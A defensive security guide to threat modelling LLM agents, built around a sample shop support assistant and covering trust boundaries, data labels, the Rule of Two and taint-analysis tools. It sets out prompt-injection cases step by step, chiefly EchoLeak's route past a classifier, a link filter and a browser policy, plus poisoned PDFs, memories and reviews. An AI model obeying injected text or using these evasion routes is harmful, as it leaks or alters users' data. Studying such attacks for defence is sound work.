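A parser should build values without executing anything, as a JSON parser does, and should either reject an argument of unknown type or leave it as a string. To choose which function to call, the program should look up the requested name in a fixed table of tools and refuse any name that is not there.

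### Data leaving the system

A reply can pass all these checks and still send a customer's private data to a stranger. Any operation that sends data outside the system is therefore a sink, even if it runs no code and changes no records. For these operations, the team has to track whether an attacker influenced the destination or the contents, and whether the contents include private data.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and Teams messages. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack that his team at Aim Security developed:

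1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for the model. The wording addresses the human recipient and never mentions an AI, which gets it past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier.
2. The email is long and repeats the instructions under many headings, such as leave of absence and staff onboarding. When a retriever splits it into passages, one of them is likely to match whatever the employee asks about.
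3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and puts both into the context.
4. Following the email, the model writes an image link and puts the most sensitive information in the context into the link's address.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links from replies. Its filter recognises the usual Markdown notation but misses a second one, which puts the address on a separate line.
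6. The browser tries to load the image without waiting for a click. A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from, excludes the attacker's server but allows Microsoft Teams. The image address therefore points to a Teams service that fetches any address it receives.
7. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, and the secret appears in that server's log.

The email also told its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something.

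According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft found no exploitation by real attackers. The flaw's severity is disputed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

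Aim Security's accounts also conflict on whether administrators could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so. *EchoLeak*, Aim Security's question-and-answer page, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email, which would have broken the path at step 3.

The link filter failed because it examined the text of the reply, where an address can take several forms. Converting the Markdown to HTML turns both notations into the same kind of image tag, so a check after conversion could remove every image whose address did not come from the program itself. The browser's policy was correctly applied just before the request, but it checked only the first site in the chain. A site that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses should not be on the policy's list of allowed sites.

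EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which the employee had to click a link. Amazon responded to a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by removing all links from the display.

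A check in the browser can't stop a request that starts elsewhere. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it in a request to the attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer could miss it. The check has to be in the tool that visits the address.

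The support assistant has exits of both kinds. The browser may load an image from the reply on line 12, and `send_email` passes its arguments to the mail company's server before any message goes out. The recipient check limits who gets the email, but the mail company still sees the text.

### Decisions and stored writes

Some harmful operations look like routine business code. Suppose the shop lets a model decide refunds:

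```
claim = model.read(customer_message, receipt_text)
if claim.approve:
    payments.refund(order.id, order.total)
```

Both arguments of `payments.refund` come from the shop's own records, so neither is tainted in the usual sense. The attacker's receipt controls only whether the call runs, which researchers call an implicit flow. Many taint trackers ignore implicit flows because following every branch would taint much of the program. The shop still loses as much money as it would if the attacker had changed an argument.

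The check before the refund should use facts that the model did not supply. The program can confirm that the order belongs to this customer, is still within the return period and has not already been refunded. It can also send the money only to the original payment method and refer large claims to a person. A false story about a damaged jacket may still succeed, as it sometimes does with human staff, but these limits cap the loss.

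A lookup can be just as harmful when it lacks an ownership check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that returned other customers' email addresses and shipping details to anyone who gave an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern of three letters and six digits, and the chatbot did not limit how many numbers a visitor could try. Parameterising the query would not have helped, because the order number itself was harmless and the program never checked who was asking.

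A plain answer can also do harm, even when the database query and the text displayed in the browser are ordinary. In an experiment by Pedro and colleagues, described in the same paper, an attacker adds a record to a job database. When a visitor later asks for vacancies, the model reads the record and answers that there are none.

A write to memory is also a sink, because of delayed taint. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sketch a case where a malicious web page causes a logged-in user's browser to save a false payment address in an assistant's memory. The write doesn't involve the model, but the model may retrieve the address when the user later asks where to send money.

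Before saving a memory, the program should verify that the request came from the user's own action and record who wrote the text. For payment details, it should also ask the user to confirm the change.

A scan for dangerous calls works from a general list of functions such as `exec()`. It misses sinks such as `payments.refund` and `memory.save`, because their danger depends on the shop's rules and on who reads the stored text later. To find these sinks, the team has to go through each tool, decision and stored field and ask what it could spend, reveal or change. The answer can change even if the operation itself does not. For example, saving a product review may be harmless to the assistant until the shop adds reviews to its search index.

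## Where to draw the trust boundaries

If a team draws a trust boundary in the wrong place, the program checks the wrong thing.

### Why server and process boundaries fail

Engineers usually draw trust boundaries around servers and processes. Suppose a customer called Ben uploads a PDF with instructions hidden in it, and another customer, Ann, later asks the support assistant about returns. A conventional diagram would lead to checks like these:

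| Connection | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's browser to the shop | Is Ann logged in? | Yes |
| Shop to orders database | Is the password correct? | Yes |
| Shop to model provider | Is the key valid? | Yes |
| Shop to mail company | Is the token valid? | Yes |

Every check passes, but Ben's instructions may still cause the model to email him Ann's order details. The checks identify the account or machine at the other end of a connection, not who wrote the text. When the model requests `send_email`, its context contains Ben's passage, Ann's question and the shop's instructions together, and the request goes out with the shop's credentials.

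Putting a component in a container doesn't make its output trustworthy. *Agentic AI and Security* points out that a container around a GitHub MCP server protects the machine if the server is insecure, but the server can still deliver issues that an attacker wrote. If the whole agent runs in a container, it can still leak any credentials stored there. Separate sessions that share a memory don't keep different users' text apart.

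### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

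Suppose the shop adds a tool that redirects parcels:

```
def change_address(order_id, address):
    return warehouse.update(order_id, address, key=SHOP_KEY)
```

The warehouse accepts this key for every order. Ben asks the assistant to send order 10482, which is Ann's, to his own address. The model requests the tool, the warehouse accepts the key, and Ben gets Ann's jacket. He doesn't need prompt injection, because the program never checks whose order it is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises verifying on whose behalf an agent acts, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

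The shop can take the customer's identity from the login:

```
def change_address(order_id, address, caller):    # the program supplies caller
    if orders.owner(order_id) != caller.id:
        refuse()
    return warehouse.update(order_id, address, key=SHOP_KEY)
```

The model must not be able to fill in `caller`, or Ben could simply ask it to put Ann's number there.

This check stops Ben from redirecting the parcel in his own session, but he can still try through Ann's. His PDF contains an instruction to redirect the customer's latest order, and the program retrieves the PDF when Ann asks about returns. The caller is Ann and the order is hers, so the check passes even though Ben chose the address. To stop this, the program needs to ask Ann to confirm the new address or keep a record of whose text influenced the request.

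The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem that involves no language model. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. Once a user has agreed to the connection, the service leaves a cookie in their browser. An attacker can then register a new client and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. To prevent this, the MCP server should ask for consent separately for each client.

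The current version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart issues an identifier and gets it back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server treats the identifier as proof of ownership, anyone who guesses it can use the cart. The same guidance recommends storing each cart under both the identifier and a user ID taken from a verified token.

### Boundaries around components

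GTKlondike's 2023 diagram was an early attempt to draw boundaries for LLM applications, and it has three of them:

- TB01 separates the model from users, websites, emails and other external sources.
- TB02 separates the model from the functions that run on the server.
- TB03 separates the model from private data.

TB01 applies in both directions, because the model's output can carry an attack on the user who reads it. GTKlondike recommends treating all model output as untrusted and giving the model no more access to data than a typical user has. Both recommendations are still sound. The diagram is a quick way to find a missing check between a model and a dangerous function.

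However, GTKlondike assumes that text from server-side functions comes only from internal channels. This assumption fails for the delivery notes returned by `find_order`. GTKlondike notes that function output can go straight back into the model, but lists only leaks of sensitive information and unintended requests as risks.

### Boundaries around the model

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security company NCC Group, draws the trust boundary around the model and treats the model as a possible attacker. Developers then deny the model anything they would deny an attacker. If a customer named Ann were using the application, the model would get at most her permissions, and ordinary access controls would protect other customers' records.

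A team can still rely on the model for useful work. In one of nccdavid's examples, a model decides when a factory has become dangerous enough to shut down. Code outside the model checks for known dangerous conditions and stops production if the model fails to.

For an application that summarises product reviews, nccdavid recommends splitting the work between two models. The user-facing model, which can take actions, never reads the reviews. It leaves a placeholder in its reply, and a second model, with no access to private data or actions, writes the summary. The program inserts the summary after the user-facing model has finished, so a hostile review can affect only the text on the screen.

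That split works only if the model that acts never has to read the untrusted text. The support assistant sometimes has to, for example when a customer wants help based on an uploaded warranty form. Limiting the model to Ann's permissions also doesn't protect her from Ben, because those permissions include redirecting her parcel.

### Boundaries around data

A team can instead draw boundaries between pieces of data, according to who wrote each one and who may read it. An integrity label records everyone who may have influenced a text, which the team can take from the writer test. A confidentiality label records everyone who may read the text. Let W(x) be the possible writers of text x and R(x) its permitted readers. When texts x and y enter the same context, their labels combine as follows:

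```
W(context) = W(x) ∪ W(y)    # anyone who may have influenced either text
R(context) = R(x) ∩ R(y)    # only people who may read both texts
```

Here is how that works for some of the shop's data:

| Text in the context | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Help page about returns | Shop | Everyone |
| Ann's order | Shop, Ann | Shop, Ann |
| Passage from Ben's PDF | Ben | Shop, Ben |
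| Help page and Ann's order | Shop, Ann | Shop, Ann |
| Ann's order and Ben's passage | Shop, Ann, Ben | Shop |

When the context contains Ann's order and a passage from Ben's PDF, the program should not redirect Ann's parcel, because Ben may have influenced the request. It also should not show Ann the reply, which might repeat something private from the PDF. A component diagram shows neither problem, because both texts come from the shop's own systems.

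Under conservative merge, the model's output has the same labels as its context. The program can compare those labels with what an operation requires:

```
may_show(output, person) = person ∈ R(output)
may_run(action, output)  = W(output) ⊆ people trusted to request the action
```

The two labels are independent. For example, an outsider wrote a public product review that everyone may read. If the review enters the context alongside Ann's order, the program may show Ann the model's answer but should not redirect her parcel without asking her.

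As a context grows, its label can gain writers and lose readers, but never the reverse. In 1976, Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of combining such labels. Relaxing a label takes a deliberate exception, such as Ann confirming an address. Without exceptions, labels would keep getting stricter (label creep), and the assistant would soon be unable to do much.

The labels also suggest a simple repair, which is to have line 10 search only the passages that Ann may read, so that Ben's PDF never enters her context. The index then has to record who owns each passage, and frameworks often lose that information when they join passages into one string. Model Context Protocol contributors have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which may make it easier to keep information about tool results.

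Most teams can start with a component diagram and limit the model's permissions as if the model were an attacker. They also need labels if one context can contain text from people who should not influence each other's actions or read each other's data, as in the support assistant.

### The lethal trifecta

Two well-known shortcuts avoid labelling each text and look only at what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

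- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

An attacker can steal private data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to the data and can send it out. One MCP server for GitHub had all three abilities. It could read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents. The support assistant also has all three, since it reads customers' PDFs and the orders database and can send email.

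The third capability is easy to overlook. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to provide it. According to *Agentic AI and Security*, a reply to a comment in an issue tracker looks internal even though the public can read it.

An agent without the full trifecta can still do damage. Suppose the shop has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates the warehouse records but cannot send anything out. One supplier hides instructions in an email telling the agent to mark a rival's products as faulty. No data leaves the shop, but staff throw away good stock. Willison presents the trifecta as a warning about data theft, and a team that used it as a general safety test would approve this agent.

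Willison writes that nobody knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability, and he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of them, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Vendors have usually fixed their products by blocking the route through which data could leave. That doesn't help people who mix tools from different sources, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

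### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

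If a task needs all three without starting a new session, which Meta defines as one with a fresh context window, the agent should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Property [C] is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changing state. The warehouse agent has all three properties, so the Rule of Two requires supervision where the trifecta does not.

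Meta's examples show how a team can remove each property. A travel assistant processes untrusted input [A] and can access private data [B], so it asks the user to confirm every booking or payment. A research agent processes untrusted input [A] and can communicate externally [C], so it runs in a browser that holds none of the user's login sessions. An internal coding agent can access sensitive systems [B] and change state [C], so it filters its data sources by who wrote them, which is a boundary around data.

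A diagram Meta published with the rule labelled each pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that combining untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. For instance, the shop could use an agent that reads product reviews [A] and hides abusive ones [C], but can see only public information. A seller could post a review that tells the agent to hide all criticism of the seller's products, and customers would lose warnings they needed.

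Meta could reply that the review database is a "sensitive system", so the agent has [B] as well. Meta's own description of an agent with only [A] and [C] supports this reading, because Meta expects an attack on such an agent to have no meaningful impact. But if "sensitive" covers every system where a change would matter, an agent with only [A] and [C] could do very little outside a test environment.

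The session limit is another weakness, because files and memories can outlast a context window. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests splitting a programming task between two sessions. The first searches the web and saves its results to a file, and the second, which has access to the code, reads that file. The file can carry an attacker's text into the second session. The article has a person read the file before the second session does. Without that step, the new session offers little protection, as in Xie and colleagues' memory tests.

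Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent can browse the internet with [A] and [C], then gain access to internal systems [B] once the program disables communication. The untrusted text stays in the context after the switch, so the program must also disable changes to the internal systems, or the agent will have all three properties.

Meta acknowledges that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in a reply. It also acknowledges that some useful agents, such as background processes that nobody watches, don't fit the rule well. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions it needs.

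### What maintainers take responsibility for

Application developers also need to know which checks the framework performs. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users. In practice, each project's maintainers state in their security policy which reports they will treat as vulnerabilities.

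LangChain launched its current reporting programme in July 2026. OpenClaw, a personal assistant with its own agent runtime, publishes a similar list of exclusions. The MCP project has a policy for its specification and official software development kits (SDKs).

| Project | What counts as a vulnerability | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Flaws in framework code that affect default behaviour or common configurations | Developers' own code, manipulated models, and settings that relax a secure default |
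| OpenClaw | Prompt injection only if the attack also bypasses a boundary | Exposure to the public internet, and operators who share a gateway without trusting each other |
| Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* | Flaws in the specification or official SDKs, such as authorisation bypasses and leaked tokens | Isolation of local servers that run with reduced privileges |

LangChain and OpenClaw both reject reports of prompt injection alone. LangChain accepts it only when it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. CVE-2025-68664 would qualify, because the attacker used the model's reply to exploit LangChain's serialiser. An attack on line 5 of the support assistant probably would not, because the shop's own code chose to run SQL that a model wrote. OpenClaw did publish an advisory for the directory-name flaw, where its own code put an attacker's text into the system prompt.

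LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, they should expect the model to delete data. The policy recommends combining protections, such as read-only permissions and a sandbox.

In a draft threat model for LangChain's Deep Agents library, *docs: add threat model for deepagents monorepo*, Kennedy (2026) proposed that the project's responsibility for prompt injection should end once it provides human approval of dangerous actions by default. A reviewer asked why prompt injection was excluded, since it interacts with many other components. Kennedy replied that developers can use any model they like, so the project can't guarantee how the model will behave. This limit is reasonable, but it depends on the approval step working. In another comment, a reviewer questioned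 whether the shell command protections listed in the draft were in the SDK at all.

Other projects exclude the model too. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for managing secrets, leaves out the model's inherent vulnerabilities. Apache Magpie, another agent framework, treats the model provider as trusted and leaves sandbox defects to the sandbox's vendor. A developer who combines such parts can't assume that any of their makers has dealt with a manipulated model.

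Packages from the same project may also have different policies. In 2024, LangChain excluded its experimental package from bug bounties. Microsoft (2025) warned that customers could use the community and experimental packages without knowing how they differed from the core package.

### When each side leaves validation to the other

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can start a server as a local program on the user's machine and communicate with it through standard input and output (stdio). The MCP maintainers state that this transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, so reports that one side can merely crash the other are out of scope.

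When an application lets its users supply the command that starts an MCP server, the SDK runs that command as designed. If the application hasn't checked the command, an attacker can run commands on the application's machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, the security company OX Security found this pattern in many products, and Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the protocol. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* counts more than ten high or critical CVEs from the research, in products including Langflow and LiteLLM. OX reports that Anthropic called input checking the developer's responsibility, but according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected".

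Anthropic's position is defensible because the stdio transport is meant to start programs, and the SDK can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. But the number of affected products shows that developers did not reliably check the commands themselves. Model Context Protocol guidance now requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command and ask the user to approve it. This protects people who install a server on their own computers, but not a hosted application when the attacker is the user approving the command.

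MCP's maintainers have limited power to fix this through the protocol. The November 2025 specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent and access controls to implementers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version shifts more security responsibilities to developers and operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

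LangChain's serialiser has the opposite problem, because the developer may have no chance to perform the check. Kennedy (2026), in *docs: security add threat models for langchain-core and langchain_v1*, proposed making users responsible for ensuring that objects passed to `load()` come from trusted sources. That works when the developer calls `load()`, but in the two serialisation flaws the library called it internally.

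Whoever has the information needed for a check should therefore perform it. The application can determine whether a start command came from its developer or from a visitor, so it has to check the command. The library can detect when its own code rebuilds an object, so it has to restrict what that code accepts. The shop has to check the recipient of `send_email`, because the mail company doesn't know which address is on Ann's account.

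## Recovering the data-flow map from source code

The support assistant is only twelve lines long, so a team can draw its data-flow diagram by hand. For a program with dozens of agents and tools, the team would rather have software build the diagram from the source code. Tools that do this for ordinary programs rely on explicit function calls, but LLM frameworks replace many of those calls with declarations.

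### What a call graph misses

Most such tools start from a call graph, which has a node for each function and an edge wherever one function calls another. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, show what it misses using a program in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK. This is a shortened version:

```
1  session    = SQLiteSession("research_memory")
2  @function_tool
   def web_search(query): ...
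3  send_email = HostedMCPTool(mail_server, require_approval="always")
4  ops        = Agent(tools=[send_email])
5  research   = Agent(tools=[web_search], handoffs=[handoff(ops)])
6  Runner.run(research, "Find recent updates and notify Alice", session=session)
```

No line calls `web_search`, and no line passes text from one agent to the other, so the call graph has no edge for either. But text from a stranger's web page can still end up in an email:

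1. The tool list on line 5 lets the research agent call `web_search`, and the result enters its context.
2. The handoff on line 5 lets the research agent transfer the task to the operations agent, along with information from the search.
3. The tool list on line 4 lets the operations agent write the arguments of `send_email`.

The shared session adds another path, because an agent can save text there that another agent reads later, although neither calls the other. The program's one safeguard, a person's approval of each email, is also just a setting on line 3.

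### Agent dependency graphs

Wang and colleagues' tool, AgentFlow, turns these declarations into an agent dependency graph. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (such as tools and MCP servers), memory, and control policies such as approval steps. Three kinds of edge connect them:

| Edge | Meaning | Example from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Two parts belong together. The edge has no direction. | `research` and `web_search` |
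| Control-flow | An agent may start a tool or another agent, possibly after passing a control policy. | `ops` → approval → `send_email` |
| Data-flow | Information may pass from one part to another. | `web_search` → `research` → `ops` |

Data can flow from a prompt to an agent, between agents, and in both directions between an agent and a tool or memory. The graph includes every path the program allows, even if the model never takes it. PRISM and Sightline are designed to identify which inputs a model used, whereas AgentFlow treats anything an agent reads as a possible influence on what it does.

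To build the graph, AgentFlow first looks for 143 framework constructs, such as `handoff` and `@function_tool`. It then matches each name to its definition, which links `send_email` on line 4 to the mail server and approval setting on line 3. Finally, it adds edges within and between agents. Connections the developer makes with custom code may be missing from the graph because they don't match any of the 143 constructs.

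A team can then search the graph for risks. Wang and colleagues search for prompt-to-tool risks, which require a data path from a prompt to an agent, a control path from that agent to a sensitive tool, and the agent's ability to supply the tool's arguments. The published rule doesn't exclude paths with an approval step, so it could report the email path above even though a person approves every message.

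The rule also starts from prompts and instructions, not from tool results. A team worried about hostile web pages would have to search for paths that start at `web_search`, which is in the same graph.

### What AgentFlow found

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python programs from GitHub. The tool supports LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. It reported 4,357 prompt-to-tool risks in 238 programs (4.4% of those analysed). The most common risk was sending data out (129 programs), followed by file access (74), SQL queries (42) and running commands or code (41). Some programs had more than one type of risk.

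Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged that 73 described real vulnerabilities. The evaluation did not include test attacks or confirmation from the programs' developers.

In 25 of the 27 false alarms, tainted data did reach the tool, but the researchers did not consider the operation dangerous enough. Thirteen read local files or chose file paths without changing anything, seven ran read-only SQL, and five were restricted calculators. The shop should still count read-only queries as a risk for the support assistant, since they could expose other customers' orders.

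The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes of these misses included custom wrappers around commands, tools attached at runtime, and some of the ways LangGraph connects state and tools.

These gaps make it hard to compare frameworks. AgentFlow reported risks in 14% of the OpenAI Agents SDK programs but only 3% of the LangChain and LangGraph ones. It recognises 48 constructs from the OpenAI SDK and 27 from LangChain and LangGraph, so part of the difference may come from the analysis rather than the programs' safety.

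AgentFlow recovers more nodes and edges than two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar. In a comparison on 60 programs, its graphs had a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges, compared with four nodes and no edges for Agent-Wiz and 2.5 nodes and two edges for Agentic Radar. These counts don't show how many of the edges are correct.

### The same command in three settings

AgentSecGraph starts from the other end, with each operation that could do harm, and collects evidence about what surrounds it. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, presents the tool in a preprint that has not had peer review. Cui's argument rests on three cases that contain the same command. Here they are rewritten for a shop whose assistant can check whether a server is responding:

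```
def check_a(host):                     # the model supplies host
    run_command("ping " + host)

def check_b(host):
    host = "warehouse.example.com"
    run_command("ping " + host)

def check_c(host):
    if host in APPROVED_HOSTS:
        run_command("ping " + host)
```

A scanner that only looks for `run_command` would report all three. In `check_a`, an attacker who influences the model can influence the command. In `check_b`, a constant overwrites the model's value before the command runs, so the attacker has no influence. In `check_c`, the attacker's value can reach the command only if it is on the approved list.

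For each operation, AgentSecGraph traces the values back through the code to their source. It records that source, the path from there to the operation, any trust boundary, privileges or guard (a check or restriction, such as an approved list), the kind of effect, and whether an agent can reach the operation. The tool labels these links "may", because finding a guard doesn't show that it works.

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories and found 23,866 candidate operations, about 356 per repository. Most are probably ordinary features, since the count includes any recognised file read or outside tool call. AgentSecGraph found evidence that outside data could reach 9,821 of the candidates (41.15%) and possible guards for 3,075 (12.88%). Even if every guard belonged to one of those 9,821, at least 6,746 operations would have a possible attacker path and no visible guard. That is about 100 per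 repository, so a team would need to prioritise them.

The percentages depend heavily on what AgentSecGraph can trace. It found a data path for 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to outside tools, which are central to what agents do. It traces values only locally in Python, and its tracing is weaker still in JavaScript and TypeScript. It found framework-specific evidence for only 3% of candidates. When it finds no data path to a tool call, there may still be one that runs through code it can't follow.

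To test the candidates in practice, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories, some in test versions with the outside effects disabled. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from being vulnerabilities under the tested conditions. The 22 can't be used to estimate the share of candidates that are exploitable because they are not a random sample, partly because a panel of language models helped decide which candidates to inspect first. They show that a dangerous operation can be adequately protected even when a path reaches it.

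A separate comparison used only nine cases, all from two repositories. For each case, Cui listed five facts: the operation, its effect, the data path, the trust boundary, and whether there was a guard. The full graph preserved 41 of the 45 facts. A version that recorded only the operation preserved 9, the maximum possible with one fact per case.

The four facts missing from the full graph are all cases where Cui had confirmed that there was no guard. The graph has no way to record a confirmed absence, so when AgentSecGraph shows no guard, a reviewer can't tell whether the developer left it out or the analysis failed to find it.

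### Rules, static tracing and test messages

Other tools use the source code to search for specific flaws. Agent Audit checks code and settings against a list of rules (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, *AGENT AUDIT*, 2026). TaintP2X traces model output through the code without running it (He, Wang and colleagues, *TaintP2X*). AgentFuzz sends test messages to a running application (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, 2025).

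| Tool | What it needs | Where tainted data starts | When it reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Source code, mainly Python, and configuration files | Function inputs, web requests and model replies | A rule matches with enough confidence |
| TaintP2X | Python source code | Model replies | A reply can reach a dangerous function, and a second model judges the path exploitable |
| AgentFuzz | Source code and a working copy of the application | A user's message | A test message triggers the dangerous operation |

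**Agent Audit** has 57 rules and gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 in ordinary code. It labels findings "block" at 0.92 or above, "warn" from 0.60 and "information" from 0.30, and hides anything lower. If it recognises a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20. This lowers a tool-function finding from 0.90 to 0.18, which hides it unless another adjustment raises the score.

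Agent Audit counts Python's `isinstance()` as a sanitizer, which can hide real flaws. The function checks a value's type, but confirming that a database query is a string doesn't make it safe to run.

Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. In the support assistant, `find_order` receives the model's SQL and runs it in the same function, so Agent Audit can trace the whole path. If the developer moved the database call into a helper function, Agent Audit could no longer connect the SQL to the call.

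Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in a set of 22 samples, with six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively. But Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and it favours a tool designed for agents because 12 of the flaws involve credentials and 10 involve MCP settings. The result is better evidence that Agent Audit can check those settings than that it can trace taint through a large program.

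**TaintP2X** follows data across functions. It starts from 97 known ways of calling a model and uses a language model to find developers' own wrappers around them. It then traces forward from the model's replies and backward from 236 dangerous functions, and keeps the paths where the two traces meet. A language model reviews these paths and discards those it classifies as safe, either because a sanitizer works or because an attacker can't influence the prompt.

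In tests by He and colleagues, TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. It detected the flaw in LangChain's math chain and the LlamaIndex flaw that let a query create files, but missed the server-side request forgery in LangChain's API chain. It also reported 101 paths in 75 of 4,772 open-source repositories. By publication, developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five of them.

The language model's review removes many false alarms but also some real flaws. On the same repositories, tracing alone produced 263 candidates, of which 95 were real. After the review, 114 remained, of which 78 were real. The share of real flaws rose from 36% to 68%, but 17 real ones disappeared. He et al. list only four wrongly rejected candidates, which doesn't match that drop.

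During its review, TaintP2X discards a model call if the prompt consists entirely of fixed text, which could be a particular problem for agents. An agent might start every morning with the fixed instruction "Deal with the new emails" and then read whatever strangers have sent. The rule could discard this call even though the framework adds the emails to the context as tool results.

**AgentFuzz** avoids some of these problems by running the program. Liu and colleagues give the example of an application that reads a tool name from the model's reply, looks it up in a list and calls `tool.run()`. The name isn't in the source code, so a static analyser may be unable to tell which tool will run. One of the tools passed part of its input to `eval()`, but only if the input contained a particular word. AgentFuzz looks for such flaws in three steps:

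1. It finds chains of calls that end in a dangerous operation. A language model reads the function and class names along each chain and writes a message that might make the agent use them.
2. AgentFuzz sends the messages and ranks them by how closely they match the tool's purpose and how near the program came to the dangerous operation.
3. It rewrites the best messages, changing either the request or the value that reaches the tool, and tries again until the operation runs with the test input or the search ends.

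Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source web applications and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. They confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, which is stronger evidence than a path in a data-flow graph. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by the time of publication.

AgentFuzz assumes that the attacker is a user typing messages, so it doesn't test what a poisoned PDF or web page could do. It also needs a working copy of the application. When He and colleagues ran it on their 35 known flaws, it could analyse only 12 and found seven of them. However, TaintP2X missed two of those seven, in AutoGPT and Vanna. If AgentFuzz finds nothing, a message that triggers a flaw may still exist.

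### Using the map in a threat model

For the support assistant, a good map would show every path by which the model can reach `send_email` or the orders database, including the one through saved conversations. It would also show that line 6 adds `send_email` without an approval step, so the team can check whether a safeguard exists elsewhere and add one if it doesn't. These tools are most useful for finding connections that exist only in a list or a setting, because reviewers of a large program can easily overlook them.

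The source code alone isn't enough to judge those paths. A single edge on the map covers both the status and the customer's delivery note in the order row from line 5. To separate them, the team has to add the writer of each field from its source inventory.

Permissions are also often missing from the source code. The shop's administrator may give the assistant a database password that lets it only read orders, or one that lets it delete them, without changing any code. AgentSecGraph has a place to record privileges but found no explicit evidence of them for any of its 23,866 candidates. Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps*, propose using static analysis to find where different users' data overlaps, followed by testing. In the support assistant, this analysis might find the shared index through which Ben's PDF can reach Ann's context.

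Remote tools are another gap, because line 6 contains only the mail company's address, not the tools its server offers. Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server and inspect its tool descriptions without using the tools, which may reveal instructions hidden in the descriptions. It has no access to the server's code, so it can't trace what the company does with the text of an email.

The team also has to add business sinks such as `payments.refund` to the tools' general lists of dangerous operations. Even then, a tracker that follows only arguments would miss the implicit flow in the refund example.

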